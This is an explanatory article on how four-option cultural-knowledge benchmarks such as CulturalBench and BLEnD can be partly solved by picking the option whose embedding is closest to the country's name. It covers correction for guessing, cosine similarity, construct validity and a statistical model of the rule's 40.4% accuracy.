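# How four-option multiple-choice benchmarks can be solved by heuristics: embedding similarity in cultural questions

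## Multiple-choice tests, chance and embeddings

A multiple-choice benchmark is a set of test questions, each with a short list of possible answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare the knowledge of language models (programs that produce text by predicting how it continues). The format is popular largely because a computer can mark it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their questions, and 18.5% used it for all of them. But the listed answers themselves contain information, and a system can sometimes use it to pick the right one without the knowledge the question is meant to test.

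Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,696 questions about customs in 45 countries and regions for *CulturalBench*, a test of cultural knowledge. They scored 40.4% on these questions with a rule that ignores the question and picks the answer most closely associated with the country's name. Interpreting that result requires knowing the score expected from random guessing and how a computer measures that association.

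### One item and its score

One CulturalBench item on clothing has the stem, or question, "What type of attire do Bengali males traditionally wear on Eid day?" The four options are a kurta pajama (a long tunic over loose trousers), a suit and tie, a T-shirt with jeans, and the kit of a sports team. The benchmark scores the kurta pajama as the correct option. The others are distractors, wrong options meant to attract people who do not know the answer.

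Chiu and colleagues relied on people from each region to decide which answers were correct. They recruited five annotators per region, chosen by nationality and by where they had lived before the age of 18, and kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. In 142 of the 1,696 items, more than one answer met this threshold. The options for those items are combinations of numbered statements, so that each item still has a single correct option.

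The model receives the stem and the lettered options, with an instruction to reply with only A, B, C or D. Chiu and colleagues also limited most models' replies to one token (a word or part of one). Other researchers use the model's probabilities instead of a written reply. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) distinguishes between comparing the probabilities of the option labels and computing how probable each option's full wording is after the stem. The model's apparent answer can depend on the method.

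The usual score on a multiple-choice benchmark is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Specialists in educational testing call this number-right scoring. Its weakness, as *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) points out, is that a lucky guess earns the same point as real understanding.

### Chance and the correction for guessing

A system that picks at random among *k* options gets one item in *k* right on average. This rate is called chance, and it is 25% with four options. Over 1,696 items, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is about one percentage point (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,696), so the score would fall between roughly 23% and 27% about 95% of the time. Random guessing therefore cannot plausibly explain a score of 40.4%.

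How much knowledge would? The traditional calculation starts from a simple picture of the test-taker. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses evenly among all *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

and solving for *p* gives the correction for guessing:

*p* = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for chance rescales accuracy so that a score at chance becomes 0, a perfect score stays at 1, and a score below chance becomes negative. With four options, 40.4% becomes (0.404 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 21%. The rule that doesn't use the stem therefore does as well as a test-taker who knows about a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest. On 1,696 items, a test-taker who knew 348 answers could expect to guess 337 of the other 1,348 correctly, for a total of 685, or 40.4%.

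Examiners in schools and universities have long used the same idea in another form. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the score as *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options per item. Someone who guesses blindly on 40 four-option items can expect 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. When no items are left blank, dividing this score by the number of items gives the *p* above.

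In that situation, Frary notes, the corrected scores are a linear transformation of the raw ones, so the ranking doesn't change. The correction is still useful for interpreting a single score and for comparing tests with different levels of chance. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, uses it for such comparisons, in the four-option form (4*s* − 1)/3, where *s* is the raw score. A raw score of 0.5 is above chance on a question with four options and one right answer, but equal to chance on a format where random guessing earns 0.5. *MuseBench* (2026), whose questions about audiovisual art vary in their number of options, applies the general formula for much the same reason.

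The 21% depends on the assumption that test-takers either know an answer or guess evenly among all the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". Frary gives the counterexample of someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one distractor on each. Guessing among the remaining three options should give 5 right and 10 wrong. The formula then awards 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, to someone who, under its all-or-nothing assumption, knows nothing.

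An accuracy of 40.4% is ambiguous in the same way. A system that can never single out the correct option could reach it by ruling out two distractors on 42% of the items and one on the rest, then guessing among the remaining options. Or it could slightly favour the correct option on every item, picking it with a probability of 40.4% instead of 25%. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases from a system that always answers a fifth of the items correctly and guesses on the rest. The figure of "about 21%" is therefore best read as a way to express the size of the effect, not as a count of known facts.

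Cues in the options break the assumption that test-takers guess evenly. In the Eid item, three options are Western dress or sportswear and the fourth has a South Asian name. A test-taker who knew only that Bengal is in South Asia would favour the fourth, and would probably get the point without knowing what people wear for Eid. An answer-option artefact is a regularity that separates correct options from wrong ones but is not part of what the test is meant to measure. A shortcut is a way of answering correctly that relies on such an artefact instead of the intended knowledge.

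### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Readers can easily see some cues, such as an option much longer than the others. Chiu and colleagues used embedding similarity, which takes a computer to measure. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts which people use in similar ways get similar lists. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, the model behind the 40.4% figure, text-embedding-3-small, produces lists of 1,536 numbers. The length is the same whether the text is one word or several pages.

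One can picture such a list as an arrow from the origin of a space with 1,536 dimensions. Two texts are then close if their arrows point in nearly the same direction, and cosine similarity measures how nearly:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where an arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions.

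With two numbers per text in place of 1,536, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let the name "Bangladesh" have the embedding (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, and give the four options of the Eid item the following embeddings, all of them invented:

| Option | Embedding | Length | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurta pajama | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
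| Suit and tie | (12, 5) | 13 | 56 | 56/65 = 0.86 |
| T-shirt and jeans | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Sports team's kit | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The suit and tie has the largest dot product only because its arrow is long. After dividing by the lengths, the kurta pajama is closest to the country's name. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so their dot product is already the cosine similarity.

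Real embeddings get their values from training on texts that occur together. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, describe the procedure for an earlier family of OpenAI models. They paired neighbouring pieces of text from the internet and used a neural network, which started out as a GPT language model, to turn each piece into a separate embedding. They trained the network on large batches of pairs, 12,288 at a time for the smallest model. In each batch, they computed the cosine similarity between the first text of every pair and the second text of every pair, then adjusted the network to bring each text closer to its true neighbour than to the 12,287 unrelated texts. Other developers also use this method, called contrastive training. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025)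 names several embedding models trained this way on pairs such as the title and body of a web page.

Two texts can end up close in the embedding space without appearing next to each other in the training data. If passages about kurtas and passages about Dhaka both tend to appear near text that mentions Eid or Bengali families, training moves them towards the same region of the space. A country's name should likewise end up near the things people write about in connection with that country. The training method for text-embedding-3-small may differ in detail from the 2022 method, but OpenAI's guide describes the result in compatible terms, as a measure of the "relatedness" of texts.

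Relatedness is a loose notion. Neelakantan and colleagues treat it as an open question whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar. Their models did well at search but were worse than earlier models at grading the similarity of sentences. Training on neighbouring texts also doesn't reward a model for placing an embedding closer to true statements than to false ones. For example, a sentence denying that Bengalis wear kurtas for Eid is still about Bengalis, kurtas and Eid.

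### What a score is evidence of

People who read that a model scored 85% on a cultural benchmark will usually conclude that it knows a lot about cultures. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports that kind of conclusion about the ability a test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. An artefact in the answer options lowers construct validity because models can then score points without the ability being tested. The size of this effect depends on how much models actually use the artefact, which cannot be determined just by showing that a rule based on it works.

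Two other faults can also raise a score, and they need different remedies. One is a model's preference for a letter or position, and the other is an artefact, meaning wording that gives away the correct option. Many models favour option A, for example, whatever its content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces much of this preference to the letters themselves. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows how easily it can be mistaken for knowledge. On Ukrainian judicial exam items with the stem hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above chance, because it answered A 92% of the time and A was correct in 29% of the items. Reordering the options exposes such a preference but does nothing about an artefact, since the telltale wording moves with the option. The embedding rule has no such preference, because the similarity between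 an option and a country's name is the same in any position.

The other fault is leakage of test items into a model's training data, which lets the model recall the answers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) found that 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, were on the open web. A leaked item can measure only memory even if its distractors are well written. Leakage is unlikely to explain the 40.4%, however, because CulturalBench dates from 2024 and text-embedding-3-small, according to OpenAI, has no knowledge of events after September 2021.

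## The CulturalBench experiment: picking the option closest to the country's name

Chiu and colleagues wanted questions about culture that would be hard for language models. They asked people to write them from their own experience, with help from an AI system, on an online platform called CulturalTeaming. The approach borrows from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately looking for inputs on which a model fails. They saw drawbacks in the more usual methods, because questions written by people alone tend to stay fixed while models improve, and methods that produce questions in bulk can carry over the skew in the models' training data.

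People working with an AI system first removed draft questions that had nothing to do with culture and corrected the grammar. The annotators for each region then voted on the answers. Each could mark as many options as seemed right, so some items ended up with more than one correct answer. The vote is a good check on whether an answer is right for the country, but not on whether the options alone give it away, because the annotators could see the question.

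The first version of the benchmark, from October 2024, had 1,227 questions. The version that Chiu and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025 has 1,696, on 17 topics including food and greetings. Both cover 45 regions. In November 2025, the public download still had only the smaller set, which other researchers have used. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists CulturalBench at about 1,230 questions.

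Coverage in the smaller set is uneven. According to Chiu and colleagues, East Asia has 211 questions and Southeast Asia 159, while the United States and Canada together have 27 and Australia and New Zealand 26. The average is 27 per region. Each question also has a true/false form, in which a model judges the four options separately, but the country-name experiment uses the multiple-choice form.

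### The rule, step by step

The embedding-similarity heuristic takes the name of an item's country and the item's four options. It then works as follows:

1. Discard the stem.
2. Use text-embedding-3-small to turn the country's name and each option into an embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the name and each option, which gives four numbers.
4. Choose the option with the largest number.

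The rule chooses the one of the four options whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the embedding of the country's name. The smaller set has 4,908 options and 45 country names, so a full run requires embedding fewer than 5,000 short texts.

The rule works like a small search. OpenAI lists search, which ranks results by relevance to a query, as a common use of its embeddings. Here the query is the country's name, the four options are the items searched, and the rule picks the top result.

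Two items from the public release show how the rule can succeed or fail. One asks what Indians traditionally prefer for decorating their skin temporarily. The other asks which of four public practices is unusual in the Netherlands. The similarities in the table are invented, but they are roughly on the scale of the averages that Chiu and colleagues report.

| Country's name | Option | Illustrative cosine | Scored as correct? |
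|---|---|---|---|
| India | Henna tattoos | **0.27** | Yes |
| India | Temporary sticker tattoos | 0.14 | No |
| India | Permanent ink tattoos | 0.13 | No |
| India | Airbrush tattoos | 0.12 | No |
| Netherlands | Cycle everywhere | **0.24** | No |
| Netherlands | Tipping generously | 0.13 | Yes |
| Netherlands | Talking loudly on the phone | 0.09 | No |
| Netherlands | Using deodorant | 0.08 | No |

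With these numbers, the rule correctly picks henna. It also picks cycling, the option people most associate with the Netherlands, but this is wrong because the question asks for something unusual there. The rule doesn't take the word "unusual" into account. Four of the first 25 questions in the public release ask for something that people in the country don't do or would find unusual. On these, a strong association with the country should tend to lead the rule to a wrong answer.

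The rule discards the stem but still receives the country's name. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) notes that CulturalBench prompts always include the country, though sometimes indirectly, as in a question about how a young Yoruba man greets his grandfather, which is filed under Nigeria. The experiment therefore differs slightly from a choices-only test, in which a system receives only the options. The rule has no information about what the question asks, such as whether it concerns food or funerals, beyond what the options reveal.

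The rule also involves no training on CulturalBench, so it can't have picked up accidental patterns in these particular questions, as a classifier fitted to a few hundred of them might. A more elaborate rule with the same inputs could well do better. Apart from sampling error, this rule's accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy achievable from the country's name and the options alone.

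### The reported result

In the first version of the paper, Chiu and colleagues reported that the rule was 40.42% accurate, which corresponds to 496 correct answers out of 1,227. If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 37.7% to 43.2%, well above the 25% expected by chance.

The questions are not quite independent. Two consecutive items in the public release ask how people in Malaysia give or receive things respectfully, and the correct option for both is "with the right hand or both hands". If the rule gets one right, it will probably get the other right too. But even if the 1,227 questions carried only as much information as half that many independent ones, the margin would grow to 3.9 points, and the result would still be far above 25%.

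Results for single countries would be much less reliable. With 27 questions and an accuracy of around 40%, the margin of error is more than 18 points either way, so one country could score 25% and another 55% by chance. Even for all of East Asia, with 211 questions, the margin is 6.6 points. Testing whether the rule works better for some parts of the world than for others would require grouping countries or writing many more questions.

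Chiu and colleagues also compared the similarities themselves. The mean cosine similarity to the country's name was 0.166 for correct options and 0.145 for the average of the options. If that average covers all four options of each item, including the correct one, then the distractors alone must have a mean of

(4 × 0.145 − 0.166) / 3 = 0.138

and the gap between correct options and distractors is 0.028 instead of 0.021. Either way it looks tiny on a scale from −1 to 1. As angles, 0.166 and 0.145 correspond to 80.4 and 81.7 degrees. A typical correct option points in a direction nearly at right angles to the country's name, and so does a typical distractor.

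A Kruskal-Wallis test, used to check whether the difference was more than chance, gave a *p*-value below 0.01. The test ranks the values from all groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher than random variation would explain. It assumes that every value is independent, but the options come in sets of four that share a country and usually a subject. If the average includes the correct options, the two groups also overlap.

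These faults probably make the test too likely to miss a real difference. Some country names may be closer than others to texts of every kind, and some subjects, such as religious festivals, may be closer than others to any country's name. These differences affect an item's correct option and its distractors alike, but they add noise when the test ranks all the values together. A better test would compare each correct option with the distractors from the same item.

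The accuracy is already such a comparison. If correct options had no tendency to lie closer to the country's name, each of the four options would be equally likely to be the closest, however much the similarities varied between items. The 496 correct answers are much stronger evidence against this than a *p*-value just under 0.01 would be. The remaining weakness is that all items about one country share a single embedding of its name. A cautious analysis would therefore repeatedly resample whole countries instead of single questions to see how much the accuracy varies.

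### Unchanged figures and combined options

The published version has 1,696 questions but gives the same accuracy, 40.4%, and the same two means, 0.166 and 0.145. It is mildly surprising that all three figures stayed the same as the dataset grew. Suppose the larger set is the old one plus 469 new questions, and the rule works equally well on both. The accuracy would round to 40.4% again only if the rule got exactly 189 or 190 of the new questions right, which has a probability of about 6%. The unchanged means are less surprising, because adding a few hundred similar items to more than a thousand changes a mean very little.

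Chiu and colleagues may have carried the embedding results over from the smaller set, though coincidence remains possible. They did recompute human accuracy, which went from 92.6% in the public release to 92.4% in the published version, but the best model's score on the true/false form is 61.5% in both. Whether they recomputed the embedding results makes little practical difference, because the margin of error on the 40.4% is 2.3 points if they did and 2.7 points if they reused the results from the smaller set of 1,227 questions.

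In 142 items, the options are combinations of numbered statements, such as "(i), (iv)". An embedding of these numerals contains no information about any country, so a rule that compares them with the country's name should do no better than chance. These items make up 8.4% of the larger set. If the rule got a quarter of them right, its accuracy on the other 1,554 would have to be 41.8% to produce the overall 40.4%.

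One could also apply the rule to the four underlying statements and count its choice as correct if that statement is true. With two true statements out of four, chance on these items would be 50%, which would raise chance for the whole benchmark from 25% to about 27%. Whichever way one handles the combinations, the figures change by about two points, much less than the rule's 15-point lead over chance.

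### From a small gap to 15 points

A difference of two or three hundredths in cosine similarity can produce such a lead because the rule only compares options within an item, so the gap matters only relative to how much those options' similarities vary. A gap of 0.028 would hardly ever change which option came first if distractors typically differed from one another by 0.3, but it would nearly always put the correct option first if they differed by 0.003.

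In a simple model, the distractors' similarities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), those of the correct options follow another with the same spread but a higher mean, and the similarities within an item are independent. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is *d*.

Now subtract the distractors' mean from every similarity and divide by the standard deviation. On this new scale, distractors have a mean of 0 and correct options a mean of *d*, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Take an item with *m* options whose correct option has the value *x*. The probability that one distractor falls below *x* is Φ(*x*), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. The rule chooses the correct option only if all *m* − 1 distractors fall below it, which has probability Φ(*x*) multiplied by itself *m* − 1 times. The last step is to average over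 all values that *x* might take, giving each a weight of φ(*x* − *d*), the height of the correct options' bell curve at that point:

accuracy = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x*)^(*m* − 1) d*x*

The integral runs from minus infinity to infinity. If *d* is 0, it equals 1/*m*, the accuracy expected by chance. For two options it simplifies to Φ(*d*/√2), and for more than two a computer can evaluate it.

With four options, a gap of 0.52 standard deviations gives an accuracy of 40.0%, and 0.535 gives the reported 40.42%. This gap is modest, and the two bell curves still overlap heavily. Against a single distractor, the correct option would come out ahead only 64% of the time. It beats all three distractors about 40% of the time, more than the 26% (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64) that independent comparisons would give, because all three comparisons involve the same correct option. When its similarity is high, it tends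 to win all three.

A gap of only *d* = 0.1 raises accuracy on a four-option test from the 25% expected by chance to 27.6%. Each further tenth of a standard deviation adds slightly more than the last, and a gap of half a standard deviation adds about 14 points in total.

The reported means imply how spread out the similarities must be for the model to hold. If the gap between correct options and distractors equals 0.52 standard deviations, then one standard deviation must be about 0.054 for a gap of 0.028, or about 0.040 for a gap of 0.021. Anyone could check the spread by computing the 4,908 similarities in the public release.

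That check would have to use the spread within items, because assuming independence is stricter than necessary. Similarities within an item probably rise and fall together, since all four options share a country and a subject, and a shift that affects all four equally doesn't change which is largest. If the correlation between them is *ρ* and their total standard deviation is *σ*, the relevant spread is *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, for example, a total standard deviation of 0.076 has the same effect as independent similarities with a standard deviation of 0.054.

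The assumption of equal spread matters more. If correct options had the same mean similarity as distractors but twice the standard deviation, the rule would still get about 35% right with four options, because the largest of four numbers is usually well above average and the more variable option is more often that high. Accuracy above chance is therefore possible without any gap between the means. The 0.52 is the gap that would produce 40% accuracy in the model if nothing else differed, and nobody has measured the gap in CulturalBench.

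### What would change with more or fewer options

Many benchmarks have more than four options per question, and some have only two. The model predicts the rule's accuracy on such tests if any added distractors are as close to the country's name as the existing ones.

Its prediction depends on every item having the same modest gap, but the items in the public release look much more varied. One asks for the main language of Japan and offers Japanese, English, Spanish and French. Another asks when families in Iran celebrate Nowruz, the Persian New Year, and the correct option contains the word "Nowruz", while the distractors are dates such as July 4th. The rule very likely works on both. It is much less likely to help with a question about the ages at which Iranian girls and boys become obliged to practise Islam. All four options are pairs of ages in almost the same words, so similarity to the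 country's name can hardly separate them.

An extreme alternative is the assumption behind the correction for guessing: the rule always succeeds on a fifth of the items and picks at random on the rest. The two models agree for four options but diverge as the number of options changes:

| Options per item | Chance | Same gap on every item (*d* = 0.52) | A fifth of items give the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
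| 2 | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 49% | 47% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 20 | 5% | 12% | 24% |

If every item has a small gap, extra options help considerably. Going from four to ten cuts the rule's accuracy from 40% to 20%, and its lead over chance from 15 points to about 10. Its accuracy relative to chance still rises, from 1.6 times to twice the guessing rate, because the cue is as strong as before and only the number of competing options has grown. If a fifth of the items give the answer away, adding options mostly removes lucky guesses. Accuracy can never fall below 20%, because a rule that picks the option closest to "Japan" will still choose the one containing "Japanese", however many French and Spanish options are added.

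CulturalBench probably lies somewhere between the two, and the public data could help show where. One could compare each correct option with each of its three distractors separately, as if the test had only two options. The correct option should win about 64% of these comparisons under the first model and 60% under the second. With more than 1,200 items, a four-point difference should be visible, though a result in between would fit many mixtures of easy and hard items. Ranking the items by the gap between the correct option and its nearest distractor would also help. A long tail of very large gaps would suggest that rewriting a limited number of questions could solve much of the problem.

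### Related experiments

No one seems to have independently replicated the result with another embedding model or another set of cultural questions. But some researchers have removed different parts of similar questions, and their designs help show what the rule does and doesn't test.

*Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024) compares models' knowledge of everyday culture in Ghana and the United States. In one condition, the models see only the four answers to each question, without the question or the context that identifies the country. Each country has two of the answers, one correct and one a distractor. The hypothesis was that models would lean towards American answers when nothing pointed to either country. This is strictly a choices-only test, and it measures which culture a model favours by default.

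The embedding rule differs because it uses the country's name. On a question from that study, the name "Ghana" might help it avoid the two American answers, but association with the country would help much less in choosing between the two Ghanaian ones. A score of 40% on CulturalBench therefore doesn't imply a similar score on a test whose distractors come from the same culture as the correct answer.

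*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) does the opposite with CulturalBench. It keeps the question and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to delete every explicit mention of a country. For example, it removes "in Bangladesh" from a question about which festival style best expresses a collective identity. The question then has no single right answer, because people in different countries would choose differently. Many CulturalBench questions depend on the country's name in this way, so it is unsurprising that a rule with access to the name has an advantage over one without it.

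One more run of the same rule could settle how much of the 15 points depends on the right country's name. This run would replace the country's name in each item with that of another country, drawn at random, and leave the options unchanged. If accuracy fell to 25%, correct options would be close to their own country in particular. If it fell only to, say, 32%, part of the effect would come from correct options tending to lie closer than distractors to country names in general, perhaps because they mention more specific customs or foods.

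## Why correct answers lie close to the country's name, and whether that is knowledge

Correct options are probably more similar to the country's name than distractors are for two reasons. People write about a country's customs in texts that also name the country, and training on these texts brings the embeddings of the custom and the name closer together. Many distractors describe things that people do everywhere or in some other country, so training does little to bring them closer to the name. How much credit the embedding-similarity heuristic deserves depends partly on how these two causes combine.

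### Two sources of the gap

In one example item from Chiu and colleagues, the question is how South Africans like to relax in both summer and winter, and the options are going for a braai, hosting a backyard barbecue, heading to a beach bonfire, and camping. "Braai" is the South African word for a barbecue, so a text that uses it is usually about South Africa, and the word's embedding should lie fairly close to the country's name. A backyard barbecue is much the same activity, but the phrase fits an American suburb, and camping isn't tied to any particular country, so the rule very likely picks the braai.

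The similarity heuristic works well only if the correct option is closely associated with the country and the distractors are not. If the distractors were a safari, a rugby match and a trip to a shebeen (a township bar), they would also lie close to "South Africa". If the correct option were "chatting with friends", it would lie no closer to the country's name than the distractor "camping" does.

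A little algebra makes the dependence explicit. Let *c* be the average similarity of correct options to the country's name, *d* that of the distractors, and *l* the average for things that are typical of the country but wrong for the question. Then

*c* − *d* = (*c* − *l*) + (*l* − *d*)

The first bracket is the advantage of a right answer over a wrong answer from the same culture. The second is the advantage of local answers over the distractors the test-writers happened to choose. The published means give only the sum, about 0.028. For a rule that ignores the stem, the first bracket should be small, because nothing in the rule favours the right local custom over another. It could still be above zero because people tend to write questions about famous customs. If the first bracket is close to zero, the rule would fall to chance on a test with only local distractors.

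### How CulturalBench got its distractors

Contributors to CulturalBench first described a custom in a sentence or two. An AI helper then drafted a question with one correct answer and three wrong ones that would be "more fitting in a different culture", such as mainstream US culture. The instructions also asked contributors what sets their culture apart from the American mainstream. Chiu and colleagues thus steered the correct options towards distinctive local customs and the wrong ones away from them, and both effects help a rule that picks the option closest to the country's name.

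The drafts did not always contain a strong cue. In the example in the instructions, the contributor writes that Chinese employers usually ask women at job interviews about their marital status. The helper's distractors are generic questions about education, favourite food, and balancing work with hobbies. The correct option, "What is your marital status?", has no obvious tie to China either, so the rule would probably do little better than chance here.

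Contributors then tried their items on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and revised them to make it fail. One tactic the platform suggested was to add an option that is true in the United States but not in the country concerned. In its example, about the age at which young Germans typically start drinking alcohol, the options are 14, 16, 18 and 21, and 21 is the American answer. Such an option can lead a model that defaults to American habits to the wrong answer. It should not mislead a rule that picks the option closest to "Germany", at least when the options are customs rather than bare numbers. The tactic can therefore make an item harder for a language model but easier for the rule.

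But testing questions against GPT-3.5 also gave contributors a reason to rewrite options that revealed the answer, since the model would probably get those questions right. In a pilot study that produced 252 questions, some contributors had no AI help apart from this test. GPT-3.5's accuracy on their questions fell from 48.9% to 37.5% by the tenth revision. The finished questions may well contain fewer obvious cues than the first drafts did.

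All this makes foreign and generic distractors likely, but how common they are is a guess, because contributors could edit the drafts and Chiu and colleagues don't report how many distractors are foreign, generic or local. Computing each option's similarity to the name "United States" would be a partial check. If distractors tended to lie closer to it than correct options do, many of them would be foreign in the way the instructions intended. The check would miss some American distractors, such as shaking hands, because Americans writing for other Americans seldom mention that the custom is American.

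### The argument that the rule is a shortcut

Chiu and colleagues take the 40.4% as a sign that models could score points "without needing to demonstrate cultural understanding". Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A CulturalBench score should reflect how well a system knows what people in a country do in the situation that the stem describes.
2. The rule discards the stem, so it gives the same answer whatever the situation is.
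3. A system that gives the same answer whatever the situation is does not show knowledge of what people do in that situation.
4. The rule still does much better than chance.

It follows that a system can earn part of a CulturalBench score without showing the knowledge that the score should reflect.

Premises 2 and 4 are hard to dispute. Premise 3 also seems right, but it concerns only knowledge of what people do in a given situation, and leaves open whether the rule draws on some other kind of knowledge. The stronger claim that the rule involves no cultural knowledge at all requires a further premise, that associating a custom with a country is not a way of knowing anything about the country.

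That further premise is doubtful. Someone who had never heard of Bangladesh could not connect it with the kurta, and much of what people call knowing a culture consists of such connections between a place and its dishes, festivals, clothes and manners. The embeddings connect braais with South Africa because texts mention them together, and texts do so because South Africans hold braais. Most people who know this without having been there also learned it from texts or from other people. On this view, premise 1 is too strict, and a test of cultural knowledge should give some credit for recognising what belongs to a country.

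### A precedent from vocabulary tests

Psychologists once treated almost the same procedure as a model of human learning. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) gave a computer program 80 synonym items from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. Each item gives a word and four options, and the test-taker picks the option closest in meaning. For "levied", the options are "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated".

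The program used latent semantic analysis, a predecessor of today's embeddings. It started with a table of how often each word occurred in each passage of an encyclopedia for students. Singular value decomposition then compressed each word's row of counts to about 300 numbers. Because the compression has to fit all the passages at once, words that occur in similar passages get similar numbers, even if they never occur together. To answer an item, the program chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to the word in the stem.

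The program got about 64% right, practically the same as the average for applicants to American colleges from countries where English is not the main language. Corrected for guessing, its score was 52%. Landauer and Dumais argued that picking up meanings from patterns of use could be a large part of how people come to know so much from so little information. According to *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, the program gained vocabulary at a rate comparable to that of schoolchildren. In *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998) later presented the method as a theory of how words get their meaning from use as well as a practical tool.

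The vocabulary result makes it hard to argue that choosing the option with the highest cosine is inherently a shortcut, since few people would conclude that a program that links "levied" to "imposed" this way has learned nothing about English. However, equal scores do not prove that the students and the program reach their answers in the same way.

In the synonym test, however, the program compares each option with the word it has been asked about, and similarity of use is close to what the question tests. The CulturalBench rule compares each option with the country's name, while the question is about Eid clothes or tipping. The precedent therefore supports only the claim that association is knowledge when it is with the subject of the question. Whether the country's name is that subject varies between items and between benchmarks.

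### When every option comes from a different country

Answering the multiple-choice items in *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is almost entirely a matter of matching an option to a country. The benchmark is built from answers that people in 16 countries and regions gave to the same 500 everyday questions. It has 37,557 multiple-choice items in English and 15,000 short-answer questions. One multiple-choice item is "What is the most common spice/herb used in dishes from Greece?" The correct option is oregano. The distractors are black pepper, cumin and epazote (a Mexican herb), which people from the United States, China and Mexico gave as answers for their own countries.

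The correct option in each item is the answer that got the most votes in the target country. The distractors are drawn from answers that got at least two votes in other countries, with at most one from each country. GPT-4 removes any candidate that means the same as an answer from the target country, or is broader or narrower than one, as "fruit" is broader than "apple". If fewer than three candidates remain, GPT-4 is instructed to make up the rest and to avoid anything that could be an answer in any country.

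Discarding the stem of the Greek item and keeping only the country's name loses very little. The options already show that the question is about herbs and spices, so only "most common" is lost, and the herb that people most associate with Greek cooking is a sensible guess at the most common one. Premise 1 of the shortcut argument fails here because there is hardly any situation to know about beyond the country.

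Other BLEnD questions require more than associating an answer with the country. All five Algerian annotators named hiking as a popular weekend activity for families, and the most frequent Indonesian answer was going to the mall. Few people would think of hiking as characteristically Algerian. Choosing the option most associated with the country should work well for questions about herbs and street food, but much less well for questions about leisure or about workplace perks, where answers such as salary and insurance recur from country to country.

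Nobody seems to have published a test of such a rule on BLEnD. The nearest evidence compares question formats. When GPT-4 answered English short-answer questions about West Java, a province of Indonesia, 55.7% of its answers matched those of local people. It got 87.9% on the multiple-choice items about the same place, or 84% after correction for guessing. For Ethiopia, its raw scores were 46.0% on short-answer questions and 66.5% on multiple-choice items. Myung and colleagues attribute the higher multiple-choice scores to their selection of questions with well-defined answers, which must explain part of the difference. The multiple-choice items also offer only one option from the right place, which probably explains another part.

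GPT-4's mistakes on the short-answer questions show why. Native speakers reviewed answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and judged 48% of those about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. Asked about food in West Java, GPT-4 kept naming seblak, a well-known local dish. For Algeria, it suggested couscous and baklava for a picnic. For Assam, in north-eastern India, it kept referring to the festival of Bihu and invented a sports competition called the Bihu Tournament.

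These are cases of association without knowledge of the particular custom. GPT-4 correctly linked couscous to Algeria but got wrong what Algerians take on a picnic. The multiple-choice items can hardly expose this error, because the recipe draws wrong options from other countries and excludes any that overlap with a local answer. Couscous would therefore rarely appear as a wrong option. Answering by association would tend to earn points in the multiple-choice format, even though it loses them in free answers.

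*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a competition based on BLEnD, extended it to 33 language-culture pairs. Each multiple-choice option again represented a different country or region, and native speakers checked that only one was correct. On the new data, GPT-4.1, used without any special method, averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers. For Morocco, it scored 84.9% on multiple choice and 43.4% on short answers in English.

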